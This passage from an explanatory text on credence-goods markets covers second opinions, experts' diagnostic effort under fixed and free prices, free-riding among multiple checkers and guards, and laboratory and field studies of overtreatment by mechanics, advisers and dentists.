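As in Colombo and Ursino's model, more honest experts can leave customers worse off, because customers become more trusting and the remaining dishonest experts take advantage. This happens when major problems are common and honest experts are rare, but the loss can be tiny. If four cars in five need engines and the share of honest garages rises from 5 to 10 percent, dishonest garages undertreat about 7 percent of major problems instead of 4 percent, and the average owner's total cost goes up by less than a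 dollar.

Xu and colleagues also add diagnosis errors to their model. If fewer than half of experts are honest, more errors lead to more deliberate overtreatment and undertreatment, because some of the dishonest experts' lies happen to be correct, which makes customers more willing to accept recommendations. If almost all experts are honest, errors make customers more suspicious, and the few dishonest experts have to lie less. In that case, more accurate diagnosis would let dishonest experts lie more, much as in Baumann and Rasch's result.

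## Does expecting another check make an expert less careful?

If customers can't see how carefully a mechanic examines a car, and they buy whatever repair he recommends, he has no reason to be careful. A second opinion could give him one, because a lazy diagnosis is unlikely to match a careful one from another garage. But it could also make him less careful. If somebody else is going to examine the car, his mistakes do less harm, and his hard work may only win a sale for the other garage.

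*Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) studies a market where both of these things happen. Its experts never lie about what they find. They choose only what to charge and whether to do the costly, unseen work of diagnosing the problem. *Determinants of Human Cooperation* (Schneider, 2017) restates the model and adds experts of differing skill. The formulas below are Schneider's, at first without the differences in skill.

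### Testing one opinion with another

Suppose a car won't start, and any one of hundreds of small parts could be the cause. Replacing the faulty part costs almost nothing. A careful diagnosis takes k = 10 dollars' worth of work and always finds the faulty part, while a careless one takes no work and always names a wrong part. As before, a working car is worth v = 1,000 dollars to its owner, and each visit costs her d = 30. She pays the repair price p whether or not the repair works, so garages have no liability. They also have no reputations and can't tell how many other garages she has visited.

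With so many parts to choose from, two careless garages will practically never name the same wrong part. If two garages agree, both must have been careful. An owner who enters the market therefore has two sensible strategies. She can buy on the first recommendation, or keep getting recommendations until two match and then buy from one of those two garages.

It never makes sense for an owner to start looking for two matching opinions and give up before finding them. Suppose garages are careful 90 percent of the time and the first two disagree. Each then has only a 47 percent chance of being right. An owner who wasn't willing to buy at 90 percent has even less reason to buy now.

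Let z be the chance that a garage is careful. Finding two careful garages takes 2/z visits on average, so the owner's expected gains are

buying on the first recommendation: zv − d − p

waiting for a match: v − 2d/z − p.

A garage's effort pays only with owners who wait for a match. The others buy whatever it tells them. When an owner is waiting for a match, a careless garage never makes the sale, and a careful one makes it half the time, because she ends up with two correct recommendations and picks one. If t is the share of visits that come from these owners, a garage is indifferent about making an effort when

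t × p/2 = k.

Since t can't be more than one, a garage will be careful only if the price is at least 2k, or 20 dollars. This is twice the cost of effort because half of all careful work ends in a sale for somebody else.

### Why some garages stay careless

Ideally, every garage would be careful and every owner would buy after one visit, for a total gain of 1,000 − 30 − 10 = 960 dollars per owner. This can't be an equilibrium, for much the same reason that complete honesty couldn't be one earlier. If all garages were careful, no owner would pay for a second visit, so a garage would lose nothing by being careless.

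Garages must therefore be careless just often enough to keep owners indifferent between the two strategies. Setting the two gains equal gives

z²v − z(v + d) + 2d = 0,

which has two solutions in the example, z ≈ 0.97 and z ≈ 0.06. Owners are indifferent at 0.97 because the first recommendation is nearly always right, so a match adds little. They are also indifferent at 0.06, because a match would take about 32 visits and use up nearly everything the car is worth. Between those two values, every owner would rather wait for a match.

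For now, suppose a regulator fixes the price at 50 dollars and garages are careful 97 percent of the time. Effort is worth its cost if 40 percent of visits come from owners who are waiting for a match, since 0.4 × 25 = 10. This happens when about 24 owners in 100 wait for a match and the rest buy at once. (The 24 make about twice as many visits each, which is how they come to account for 40 percent.)

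The price and the cost of effort don't appear in the equation for z, so garages would be no more careful if better equipment halved the cost of a careful diagnosis. Fewer owners would wait for a match. The garages would keep the saving, and owners would be no better off on average, since both strategies are worth the same to them.

Skill has a similar effect in the extension Schneider wrote with Kilian Bizer. Suppose half the garages have mechanics skilled enough to find the right part half the time without trying. Effort is then worth only half as much to these garages, so they make an effort only if the price is at least 40 dollars. Above that price, diagnoses can still be right 97 percent of the time, as they were when no garage was skilled. The unskilled garages are always careful, and the skilled ones are careful with about 87 percent of cars.

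### What undercutting does

When garages set their own prices, a diagnosis fee can't reward care, as in the market with discounters, and competition pushes it down to zero. Garages are then paid for effort only through the price of the repair.

Suppose all garages charge 50 dollars and are careful 97 percent of the time, and one cuts its price to 45. An owner who waits for two matching diagnoses, and gets one of them from this garage, will buy from it because it is cheaper. The garage wins every such sale instead of half. The lower price also makes owners a little more willing to buy from it without checking, which lets it be slightly less careful, but its reliability falls by less than 0.02 percentage points. Owners can work this out, and they go there because they still come out almost 5 dollars ahead.

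The same thing would happen at any other price, as long as diagnoses are this reliable. Experts can't sustain high effort under price competition because customers are right to switch to an expert who cuts the price.

At z = 0.06, a garage can't attract customers by cutting its price. Suppose all garages charge 25 dollars and one lowers its price to 24. Its reliability falls from about 6.2 percent to 6.0 percent. If an owner already has one correct diagnosis, a second from this garage would save her about 484 dollars in further visits, so the drop in reliability costs her about 90 cents. The one-dollar discount is worth only about 6 cents to her, because she benefits from it only if this garage is right, so she stays away.

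So garages are nearly always careless in the only equilibrium with trade that survives undercutting. The table compares the two markets.

| | Price fixed at 50 dollars | Garages set prices, and all charge 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful diagnoses | 97% | 6% |
| Owners who buy on the first recommendation | 76% | 89% |
| Average visits per owner | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Average gain to an owner, in dollars | 888 | 7 |
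| Average profit per owner for garages, in dollars | 38 | 22 |

Even the outcome in the second column is possible only under favorable conditions. With garages this careless, no owner will pay more than about 32 dollars for a repair, and no garage will make an effort for less than 20. If a careful diagnosis cost 20 dollars instead of 10, the price would have to be at least 40, and the market would close. The outcome also requires at least 33 garages, because with fewer, owners who want a match could run out of garages to visit.

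When garages set their own prices, cheaper visits make them less careful. If a visit costs 100 dollars, garages are careful 23 percent of the time. If it costs 10 dollars, they are careful 2 percent of the time, and owners will pay only about 10 dollars for a repair, which is too little to reward any effort. Cheap visits make owners more willing to try a garage that cuts its price, even if it is somewhat less careful, so diagnoses must become even less reliable before owners stop following price cuts. When prices are fixed, cheaper visits have the opposite effect in the better equilibrium. Garages are careful 87 percent of the time when a visit costs 100 dollars and 99 percent when it costs 10.

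### Fixing the price

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky conclude that limiting price competition through price control raises welfare. In the working version of their paper (1998), they considered several kinds of contract. None achieved the best outcome possible when effort cannot be observed, and under some, nobody gained from trade.

The danger in this market is undercutting, so a minimum price matters and a price cap wouldn't help. No garage wants to charge more than the others, because an owner with two matching recommendations would buy from the cheaper garage.

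The fixed price affects who gets the gain much more than it affects the total. At 20 dollars, every owner waits for a match, owners gain 918 dollars each, and garages make no profit. At 938 dollars, almost every owner buys at once, which saves visits and effort. The total gain is then about 928 dollars, the highest under any fixed price in the example, but garages get all of it. A regulator who cares about customers would accept a slightly smaller total and choose a price near 20 dollars.

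Fixing the price doesn't guarantee careful work either. The equilibrium at 6 percent still exists if owners are willing to pay the fixed price, and there is another in which no garage makes an effort and owners stay at home. Still, there is some reason to expect care near 97 percent, because a market is unlikely to stay at 6 percent. If garages become slightly more careful than that, all owners wait for a match, every garage profits from making an effort, and care rises toward 97 percent, though if they become slightly less careful, owners stop checking and care disappears.

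The collapse under free prices is this dramatic partly because the model treats careless diagnoses as worthless and gives customers no recourse when a repair fails. A mechanic who guesses at a common fault is often right. And if he had to refund the price of a failed repair, he would have a reason to be careful that didn't depend on second opinions at all. (Experts in the laboratory also try harder than the model predicts.)

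### When another check rewards care and when it replaces it

Second opinions have two opposite effects on effort in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's market. A careless garage loses the sale if the owner compares its diagnosis with others, which rewards care. But a careful garage may also lose the sale to another careful one, which makes care less worthwhile. Because of this second effect, the price must be at least 2k instead of k. If owners insisted on three matching opinions, each careful garage would get only a third of those sales, and the price would have to be at least 3k.

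Outside that market, a later check can weaken effort in another way, by catching the error before it does any harm. A little arithmetic shows which effect is stronger. Suppose an expert makes an error and the next check catches it with probability q. If nobody catches it, the error costs him L, perhaps because he is liable or because he cares about the customer. If the next check catches it, he loses R instead, which might be a sale, a bonus or his good name. Avoiding the error is therefore worth

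(1 − q)L + qR = L + q(R − L)

to him. With no later check, it would be worth L. Another check makes him more careful if R is greater than L, and less careful if R is smaller.

For example, a junior accountant might lose 100 dollars if an error in her work reaches the client. A senior colleague catches four out of five of her errors. If he fixes them quietly, so that R is zero, avoiding an error is worth only 20 dollars to her. If each error he catches costs her 150 dollars of her bonus, avoiding one is worth 140 dollars, even though he catches the same share of errors.

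In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's market, L is zero, since an owner who buys a useless repair pays for it anyway. Being compared with another garage can therefore only make a garage more careful. But an expert who has a lot to lose from an uncaught error is more likely to relax when he knows somebody will check his work. So although liability gives experts a reason to be careful when they work alone, it also means that a later check must carry a larger penalty to avoid making them less careful.

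In this calculation, a check that catches nothing has no effect on how careful the expert is. Real people may respond to such a check anyway. *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, by Sah and Loewenstein, reports experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they merely knew that a second opinion was available. The bias was greater when they knew the second opinion was a poor one.

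### Checkers who share the benefit

R is often zero when several people check the same work and want the same result. A checker here is any person or AI system that reviews work and passes or rejects it. The next two calculations are illustrations and aren't based on data.

In the first model, a document contains one error, and every checker gains b = 0.5 if any of them finds it. Each checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which equals their chance of finding the error and lowers their payoff by e²/2. The checkers act independently and can't see each other's effort.

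A lone checker chooses e = 0.5, where a little more effort would cost as much as it gains. With n checkers, one checker's effort makes a difference only if all the others miss the error, so each chooses

e = b(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹.

With two checkers, e = 0.5(1 − e), so each has a one-third chance of catching the error. With three, each has a chance of about 0.27. The chance that everyone misses the error falls from 0.50 with one checker to 0.44 with two and 0.39 with three. If each checker worked as hard as a lone one, it would fall to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three.

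Extra checkers still help in this example, and the total burden of effort is even slightly lower, because small amounts of effort are not very burdensome. But they help far less than one would expect from the simple multiplication, and even ten checkers would miss the error 23 percent of the time.

The two checkers would both prefer to work harder if they could be sure that the other would too. The effort that is best for them jointly is 0.50 each, the same as for a lone checker. A penalty can achieve this without any agreement. Suppose a checker who misses the error loses r whenever the other one finds it. Each then chooses

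e = b/(1 + b − r).

With r = 0.5, effort returns to 0.50 and the chance of a miss falls to 0.25. With r = 0.75, effort rises to 0.67 and the chance of a miss falls to 0.11. As in the earlier condition, the second checker makes the first more careful when the penalty for being caught out exceeds the 0.5 loss from an uncaught error.

### When one careful check is enough

In the second calculation, each checker either checks fully, and is certain to find the error, or doesn't check at all. The effort of checking offsets a fifth of what each checker gains when anyone finds the error. A lone checker always checks, but when there are two or more, each would prefer that someone else do it.

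This is the volunteer's dilemma. Diekmann (1985) introduced it in *Volunteer's Dilemma* to model situations where one volunteer can provide something for the whole group. He connected it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968, when they studied why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Volunteering is better than doing nothing if nobody else will volunteer and worse if somebody will, so no strategy is best whatever the others do.

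Let U be the benefit to each person when somebody volunteers, K the cost of volunteering, and N the number of people. A person who volunteers gets U − K for certain. A person who doesn't gets U unless all the others hold back too. In the equilibrium where everybody behaves alike, these must be equal, so the chance that all the others hold back is K/U. Diekmann (1993) gives the resulting chance that any one person holds back as

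(K/U)^(1/(N − 1)).

With K/U = 0.2, each of two checkers skips the check 20 percent of the time, so both skip it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. With three checkers, each skips it 45 percent of the time, and all three skip it 9 percent of the time. The table shows these results next to those from the first calculation.

| Number of checkers | Effort of each, when effort can vary | Chance that all miss the error | The same chance if effort stayed at 0.50 | Chance that nobody checks, when checking is all or nothing |
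|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.125 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.17 |

In the last column, adding checkers makes it more likely that nobody checks. For any one checker, the chance that all the others skip the check is always 20 percent, however many others there are. Nobody checks only if this checker skips it too, and each checker does so more often in a larger group. Each person's expected payoff is U − K, the same as if that person had done the work alone. Experiments have not supported the prediction that larger groups fail more often.

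*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that when people volunteer anonymously, the chance that nobody acts still rises with the size of the group, even if only one of the volunteers has to do the work.

The two calculations give different answers about whether extra checkers help because they make different assumptions about how burdensome checking is and how well it works. In the first, a little effort is almost no burden, so everyone makes some. In the second, even starting is a burden, as when a reviewer has to read a long report before she can find anything wrong with it. The second also assumes that one check is always enough, which biases the example against extra checkers, since their main use is to find what the first one missed.

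The volunteer's dilemma has other equilibria, in which one person always volunteers and the rest never do. Diekmann notes that groups usually can't reach these without coordination. An organization can coordinate by naming one person who must do the check. In the example this brings the chance of failure back to zero, even if ten people could have done it.

### More guards, less security?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Engineers make systems more reliable by adding spare parts, so that one can fail without disaster. Sagan argued that the same approach can make a site less secure, for three reasons:

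- Adding parts can add ways for everything to fail at once. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but it is also one more engine that could catch fire. Similarly, every new guard might be working for the terrorists.
- Guards who know that others are on duty may leave the job to them. Sagan calls this "social shirking".
- Managers who feel safer may take more risks, for example by running more hazardous facilities.

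Only the second is about effort. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, endorses it and gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that the error got through partly because there were so many of them. But that is a guess about a single accident. If the reviewers had all relied on the same faulty drawing, for instance, even careful ones would have missed the error.

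In Sagan's numerical example of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards, nobody does anything. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the conclusion depends on this assumption. If each extra guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of what it was, or by only 5 percent, the result changes a great deal. The table shows the results for all three cases, assuming that the site is secure if at least one guard does the job and that guards succeed or fail independently.

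| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15 percent per added guard (Bunn) | Each loses 5 percent per added guard (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

Bunn considers Sagan's version less plausible because many facilities worldwide employ large numbers of guards, so the people who run them evidently don't think effectiveness collapses after a handful. This is weak evidence, since those people could be wrong, and guards rarely face a real attack that would show whether they are. Bunn's larger point is that nobody knows the true shape of the curve, and that it can't be worked out from first principles.

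Bunn also gives reasons why an extra guard might make the others more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and that they expected their colleagues to run too. With enough colleagues to win, they might stay and fight. When a job takes several people, each person's effort can be worth more if the others do their part, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma it is worth less. A larger force can also have two people present for every critical task, so one traitor can't act alone.

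But Bunn also adds to Sagan's list of dangers. A site that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, check recruits' backgrounds less thoroughly, or hold down pay.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) and an earlier version of that paper describe others who questioned different parts of the argument. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. Yellman thought Sagan had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. Carroll argued that redundancy's most important effect is to make people feel safe.

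Ghaffarzadegan also simulated a site whose managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. Shirking alone didn't lower security, because the managers kept hiring until they reached their target, but they paid for many more guards than a diligent force would have needed. Infiltration did lower security, and shirking made this worse because it led to more hiring, which let in more infiltrators. These results also depend on the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55 percent, however many colleagues he has, which means enough hiring can always make up for shirking.

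The exchange between Sagan and Bunn didn't settle how much guards shirk. At a panel discussion recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that the exchange had made them both realize how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. The two went on to produce a book on the subject.

Bunn suggested in 2004 that the mock attacks American nuclear sites already have to undergo could provide better evidence on guard numbers. A mock attack could also make guards more careful, if it shows which of them failed and they expect to be held responsible. But guards know when a test is under way, so they may be diligent during it and go back to relying on each other afterward.

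## Do people in laboratory markets behave as the models predict?

In a laboratory market, researchers can assign each customer's problem, pay everyone by the model's rules and record every choice, so they know who lied and who skipped the work. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to find out whether a guard was watching or whether a mechanic believed his own diagnosis.

### Does the option of a second opinion reduce overtreatment?

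In *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) set up markets in which experts could profit from overtreatment. Customers in one market could not get a second opinion, while those in the others could get one by paying either a high or a low search cost.

The option of a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment, as the theory predicts, but a lot remained. Among sellers of second opinions, the overtreatment rate was 58 percent, which Colombo and Ursino used to fit their model.

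Cheaper search had a stranger effect. Customers sought significantly more second opinions, but overtreatment didn't fall. The fixed-price model predicts something close to the reverse. In the running example, halving the cost of a visit makes garages more honest, so owners check *less* often, and the share who make a second trip falls from 47 percent to 41. (That example is about overcharging. With overtreatment the numbers would differ, but exaggeration and checking would both still fall.)

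One interpretation is that customers searched more simply because it was cheaper, while sellers didn't react to the extra checking. Reaching the equilibrium is difficult for people who have just learned the rules.

Cheaper search was still useful. Mimra and colleagues found that second opinions saved more in treatment costs than they added in search costs when search was cheap, but efficiency didn't rise when search was expensive. (In the working version of the paper, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2014) had reported the gain in efficiency without this condition.)

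The experimenters fixed the prices, so this result can't test the theory's more worrying prediction, that lower search costs can make experts less honest by shrinking the profit on honest work.

### Research before the visit, or a second opinion after it

In *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts*, Agarwal, Liu and Prasad (2019) ran markets in which experts chose how much effort to put into a diagnosis. In one version, customers could pay to research their problem before the visit. In another, they could get a second opinion after the diagnosis. In the baseline, they could do neither.

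Experts worked harder in the market where customers could do research first, and that market was more efficient than the other two. Customers also preferred research to second opinions. When Agarwal and colleagues made research cheaper, efficiency improved.

It isn't obvious that research should work better than the other kind of checking, since a careless expert risks losing a sale under both. Research could even have made experts lazier, because a customer who already has a good idea of what is wrong depends less on the expert's diagnosis.

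The order may matter because a customer who decides whether to check after hearing the diagnosis bases that decision on what the expert has told her, so a careless expert can pick the verdict least likely to send her elsewhere. If she does her research before she arrives, he can't influence that decision, and he has to allow for the chance that she will immediately recognize a bad diagnosis. Her research also doesn't depend on anyone else's diligence, whereas a second expert faces the same temptation to skip the work as the first.

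Agarwal and colleagues found that customers made optimal decisions given how much information they had bought. In another laboratory market, Schneider, Meub and Bizer (*Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services*, 2016) gave customers an unreliable hint about how serious their problem was and found them generally reluctant to accept expensive treatment. That reluctance protects customers with minor problems but can hurt those who need the expensive treatment.

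### Unseen effort and price competition

In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's theory, experts who can undercut each other make almost no effort. Schneider and Bizer (2017) tested this in *Expert qualification in markets for expert services* with 360 participants in 45 separate markets. Each market had four customers and four experts, who kept their roles for 15 rounds. The experimenters reshuffled the experts on screen every round, so no expert could build a reputation.

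In each round, every customer's problem is a hidden number, such as 0.12. An expert who makes an effort, which costs him one coin (5 euro cents), tells her the right number. Without effort, an unskilled expert always gives a wrong number, and a skilled one is right half the time. The customer can visit up to four experts, and she knows that two matching numbers are always right. A repair is worth 13 coins to her if it is based on the right number and nothing otherwise.

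In half the markets, prices were fixed at 5 coins for a repair and 2.20 for a visit. At these prices, the model predicts that 64 percent of diagnoses will be correct, the rate at which customers are indifferent between buying at once and waiting for a match. In the other markets, experts set their own prices. Competition should then push the diagnosis fee to zero, leaving a visit cost of 0.20 coins, and only an accuracy of 3 percent could survive undercutting. At that accuracy, a customer with four experts to choose from would almost never find a match, so she would stay at home and the market would collapse.

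Schneider and Bizer also varied how many of the four experts were skilled. "Few" in the table means one, and "many" means three.

| | Fixed prices, few skilled | Free prices, few skilled | Fixed prices, many skilled | Free prices, many skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 88 | 88 | 96 |
| Correct diagnoses | 74% | 67% | 79% | 73% |
| Customers who bought on the first diagnosis | 14% | 23% | 16% | 30% |
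| Customers who waited for a match | 68% | 67% | 75% | 63% |
| Problems solved, predicted | 70% | 0% | 82% | 0% |
| Problems solved, observed | 76% | 82% | 87% | 81% |
| Share of possible gains from trade | 63% | 70% | 74% | 71% |

(The last row leaves out the 12 coins that each customer received every round. Schneider and Bizer count them in their efficiency rate, so even a market without any trade would score 48 percent.)

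The market did not collapse as predicted. Experts charged almost 3 coins for a diagnosis rather than the predicted zero, and they made an effort far more often than in the theory. Schneider and Bizer find it surprising that customers kept coming at these prices, since in theory customers would have done better to leave. But the experts were careful enough that customers gained by coming, averaging 208 coins over the 15 rounds in one kind of free-price market and 221 in the other, compared with 180 for staying out of the market.

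The evidence that price competition did harm is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Schneider and Bizer conclude that it reduces efficiency. In markets with many skilled experts, the share of problems solved fell from 87 to 81 percent, but this drop is only weakly significant. In markets with few skilled experts, the share rose from 76 to 82 percent, which could be chance. The better evidence of harm is that the share of correct diagnoses fell significantly in markets with few skilled experts, from 74 to 67 percent. With only 11 or 12 independent markets of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects in either direction.

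In an experiment where experts could build reputations, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013, *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*) found significantly more fraud under price competition than with fixed prices. They argue that falling prices kept experts from competing on quality.

The free-price markets also seemed not to have settled. The average diagnosis fee was about a fifth lower in the second half of the experiment, and the price of a repair was about a third lower. Experts who charged less than their rivals earned more, as the theory predicts. Fifteen rounds are enough to show that a market doesn't collapse at once, but too few to rule out a slow decline.

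Skill had the predicted effect on effort but not on results. In the fixed-price markets with few skilled experts, skilled experts made an effort 45 percent of the time and unskilled ones 74 percent. In theory, this lower effort should cancel out the benefit of having a larger number of skilled experts, so that training them is wasted. But with fixed prices, increasing their number significantly raised both the share of problems solved and the gains from trade. With free prices, it made no clear difference.

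The predictions about customers were furthest off. In the fixed-price market with few skilled experts, the model predicted that 82 percent of customers would buy on the first diagnosis, but only 14 percent did. Waiting cost them little. Given how accurate the diagnoses actually were, buying at once would have earned customers about 2.4 coins a round on average, and waiting for a match about 1.8. The difference is worth 3 euro cents, and waiting was much less risky, so it is not surprising that customers kept doing it.

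Because customers so often waited for matching opinions, careful experts made most of the sales. Both kinds of expert made an effort more often than the theory predicts, but they would have earned more by always making one.

### Advisers who know that someone else will be asked

In the markets above, an expert can lose a sale when a customer gets another opinion. Sah and Loewenstein studied what happens to advice when that threat is missing, and then when advisers have other reasons to be careful.

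An adviser sees a grid of 900 dots, of which 301 are filled. An estimator sees only nine of them and has to estimate how many of the 900 are filled. The estimator gets $5 if her estimate is within 10 of the right number. The adviser gets $5 if her estimate is too high, and $10 if it is at least 100 too high. The estimator knows how the adviser is paid. In the first three experiments the adviser also knows the right number, so any exaggeration is deliberate.

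The second adviser earns money only if the estimate is accurate, so he has no reason to exaggerate. In the first two experiments he can study the whole grid, but nobody tells him the answer.

The four experiments had 390, 686, 536 and 1,264 participants, most of them university alumni who took part online. In the table, "exaggeration" is the average amount by which the first adviser's number exceeded the truth.

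| Experiment | What the first adviser knew about a second opinion | Exaggeration, in dots | Estimates within 10 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There was none | 120 | 29% |
| 1 | Nothing, although there was one | 92 | 47% |
| 1 | She would get one free | 173 | 49% |
| 2 | There was none | 112 | 22% |
| 2 | She could buy one for 2 dollars | 173 | 40% |
| 2 | She would get one free | 183 | 44% |
| 3 | Well informed, costs 50 cents | 70 | 80% |
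| 3 | Well informed, costs 3 dollars | 115 | 46% |
| 3 | Poorly informed, costs 50 cents | 142 | 16% |
| 3 | Poorly informed, costs 3 dollars | 157 | 9% |
| 4 | There was none; one round only | 46 | 23% |
| 4 | She would get one; one round only | 70 | 47% |
| 4 | There was none; perhaps more rounds | 37 | 21% |
| 4 | She would get one; perhaps more rounds | 31 | 36% |

In the first experiment, 79 percent of advisers who knew about the second opinion exaggerated by at least 10 dots, compared with 51 percent of those who didn't. In the second experiment, advisers exaggerated about as much when the person they advised only had the option to buy another opinion, so they don't need to be sure that anyone will consult a second adviser.

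The third experiment varied the quality and the price of the second opinion. A well-informed second adviser knew the right number, and a poorly informed one had 10 seconds to look at the grid. First advisers exaggerated least when the second opinion was both good and cheap. But this experiment had no group without a second opinion, so it doesn't directly show that a good, cheap one improves advice. Sah and Loewenstein infer this by comparing the 70 dots with the 120 and 112 in the earlier experiments, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't formal.

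The fourth experiment reintroduced something like the threat of losing a customer. Advisers no longer knew the right number, and they earned 5 dollars if the customer's estimate was accurate and 8 dollars if it was at least 100 too high. Some were also told that there might be further rounds and that the customer could switch advisers after each one. Advisers again exaggerated more when there was a second opinion if they expected only one round, but the second opinion made no difference if repeat business was possible. The evidence that repeat business changes the effect of a second opinion is only marginally significant.

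This pattern fits the condition under which a later check makes an expert more careful. In the first two experiments, an adviser whose number turned out to be wrong lost no future customers and paid no fine. A model with purely selfish advisers would predict no improvement in their advice, but it wouldn't obviously predict worse advice.

Despite the extra exaggeration, people with access to a second opinion did better than those without one in all three experiments that compared them. In the first experiment, whether the first adviser knew about the second made no measurable difference to their accuracy. Sah and Loewenstein think the worst case may be a second opinion that is available but unused, since it can make the first adviser more biased without correcting him. That could easily happen, because the more people trusted the first adviser, the less likely they were to buy another opinion,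 and their decision to buy had no clear connection with how biased his advice was.

### Lower effort, moral licence or strategy?

Lower effort can't explain the results of the first three experiments, because the first advisers were given the answer. It could have contributed in the fourth, where they had to judge the grid themselves. But careless estimates should be more scattered, not just higher. With a single round, the advisers' numbers were higher on average when there was a second opinion, but their spread was almost the same (the standard deviation was 118 dots with a second opinion and 117 without). So the experiments measure bias and provide little evidence on whether an extra check makes people work less.

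Sah and Loewenstein favor a form of moral license as the explanation, in which the second opinion gives advisers an excuse. Advisers may feel that they owe less to someone who doesn't trust them, or that the relationship is now just business. Advisers who knew about a free second opinion were more likely to say that they had wanted to maximize their own pay and cared less about helping. In the second experiment, they also rated exaggeration as less unethical.

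That evidence has weaknesses. The advisers answered these questions after giving their advice, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. One of the statements they rated was "I exaggerated my recommendation", and we would expect agreement with that to go along with exaggerating. The answers also don't always match the behaviour. Advisers who knew that a second opinion was available for a price exaggerated about as much as those who knew it was free, but they rated exaggeration as no more ethical than advisers did when no second opinion was available. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that these advisers were less aware of their excuses or less willing to admit to them, which is possible but hard to test.

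The other possible explanation is that advisers exaggerated strategically, but this fits the third experiment badly. An adviser who expects a second opinion to dilute his number might raise that number to compensate. He would have had good reason to, since in the second experiment people gave the first adviser's number about five times as much weight when it was the only one they had. In the third experiment, however, advisers exaggerated most when the second opinion was poor and expensive. Only 18 percent of people bought that opinion, so advisers had little need to offset it.

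Sah and Loewenstein conclude that advisers facing a good, cheap second opinion exaggerated less because they feared exposure. A simpler possibility is that exaggerating had become pointless. Of the people offered that opinion, 79 percent bought it and then practically ignored the first adviser. An adviser with even a slight preference for honesty might as well tell the truth in that position. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a version in which the second opinion exposes the first adviser only after the estimate is final would help.

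### Why people searched too little in one market and too much in another

According to Schneider, customers in Mimra and colleagues' experiment bought significantly fewer second opinions than the theory predicted. Mimra and colleagues suggest that these customers thought most experts were honest. In Schneider's own experiment with Bizer, customers bought far more second opinions than predicted, which Schneider and Bizer attribute to risk aversion.

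These explanations are compatible because misplaced trust costs different amounts in the two markets. An overtreated customer pays too much for a treatment that works, while a customer who trusts a careless expert in Schneider and Bizer's market pays for a repair that does nothing. A cautious person could reasonably accept the first risk and avoid the second.

Experts weren't purely selfish either. In Schneider and Bizer's experiment, those who had sold more repairs in one round made more effort in the next. A selfish expert would have made less effort, since it is safe to neglect customers who buy without much checking. Schneider suggests that experts felt some obligation to customers who had trusted them.

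The predictions that held up best followed from one side's own incentives. Sellers overtreated less when customers could go elsewhere, skilled experts made less effort than unskilled ones, and undercutting rivals was profitable. The predictions that failed mostly require each side to work out what the other is doing and adjust until nobody can gain by changing again. On that reasoning, cheaper search should have reduced overtreatment, extra skill should have been wasted under fixed prices, and freely set prices should have destroyed the market. The models also leave out the excuse that a second opinion seems to give an adviser who has nothing to lose.

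## Do second opinions help in real repair shops and clinics?

Researchers can study how working experts behave by sending them trained customers whose problem is already known and recording what each expert recommends or charges. In one such study, a patient told dentists he was waiting for a second diagnosis, and in another, customers told computer repair shops they already had a first diagnosis.

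### A patient who is waiting for another diagnosis

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent the same man to 180 dentists. He had a spot of decay that hadn't gone through the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a spot, and four dentists working with the researchers each confirmed he needed no treatment. He took the same x-ray to every visit and asked for a checkup.

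Fifty of the dentists, or 28 percent, recommended at least one filling. Gottschalk and colleagues count this as overtreatment, although the man never had the work done. These dentists proposed one to six fillings, at an average price of 535 Swiss francs, and together they picked out at least 13 different teeth.

On half of the visits, the man mentioned that he had uploaded his x-ray to a website where dentists give free advice, just out of curiosity, and that he hadn't had a reply yet. He also varied his clothes, coming either as a student with an old backpack or as a bank employee in a good suit. The working version of the paper, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), gives the share of dentists who recommended a filling in each case, with 45 visits behind each combination:

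| | Ordinary visit | Patient mentions the website |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed as a student | 38% | 27% |
| Dressed as a bank employee | 20% | 27% |
| All visits | 29% | 27% |

Mentioning the website made no significant difference, overall or for either set of clothes. But with 90 visits in each group, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so mentioning the website could still have cut overtreatment by half.

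The signal may have raised the bill for the checkup itself. Dentists charged for unnecessary diagnostic items on 18 of the 90 visits where the man mentioned the website, compared with 9 of the others. (This difference is only weakly significant.)

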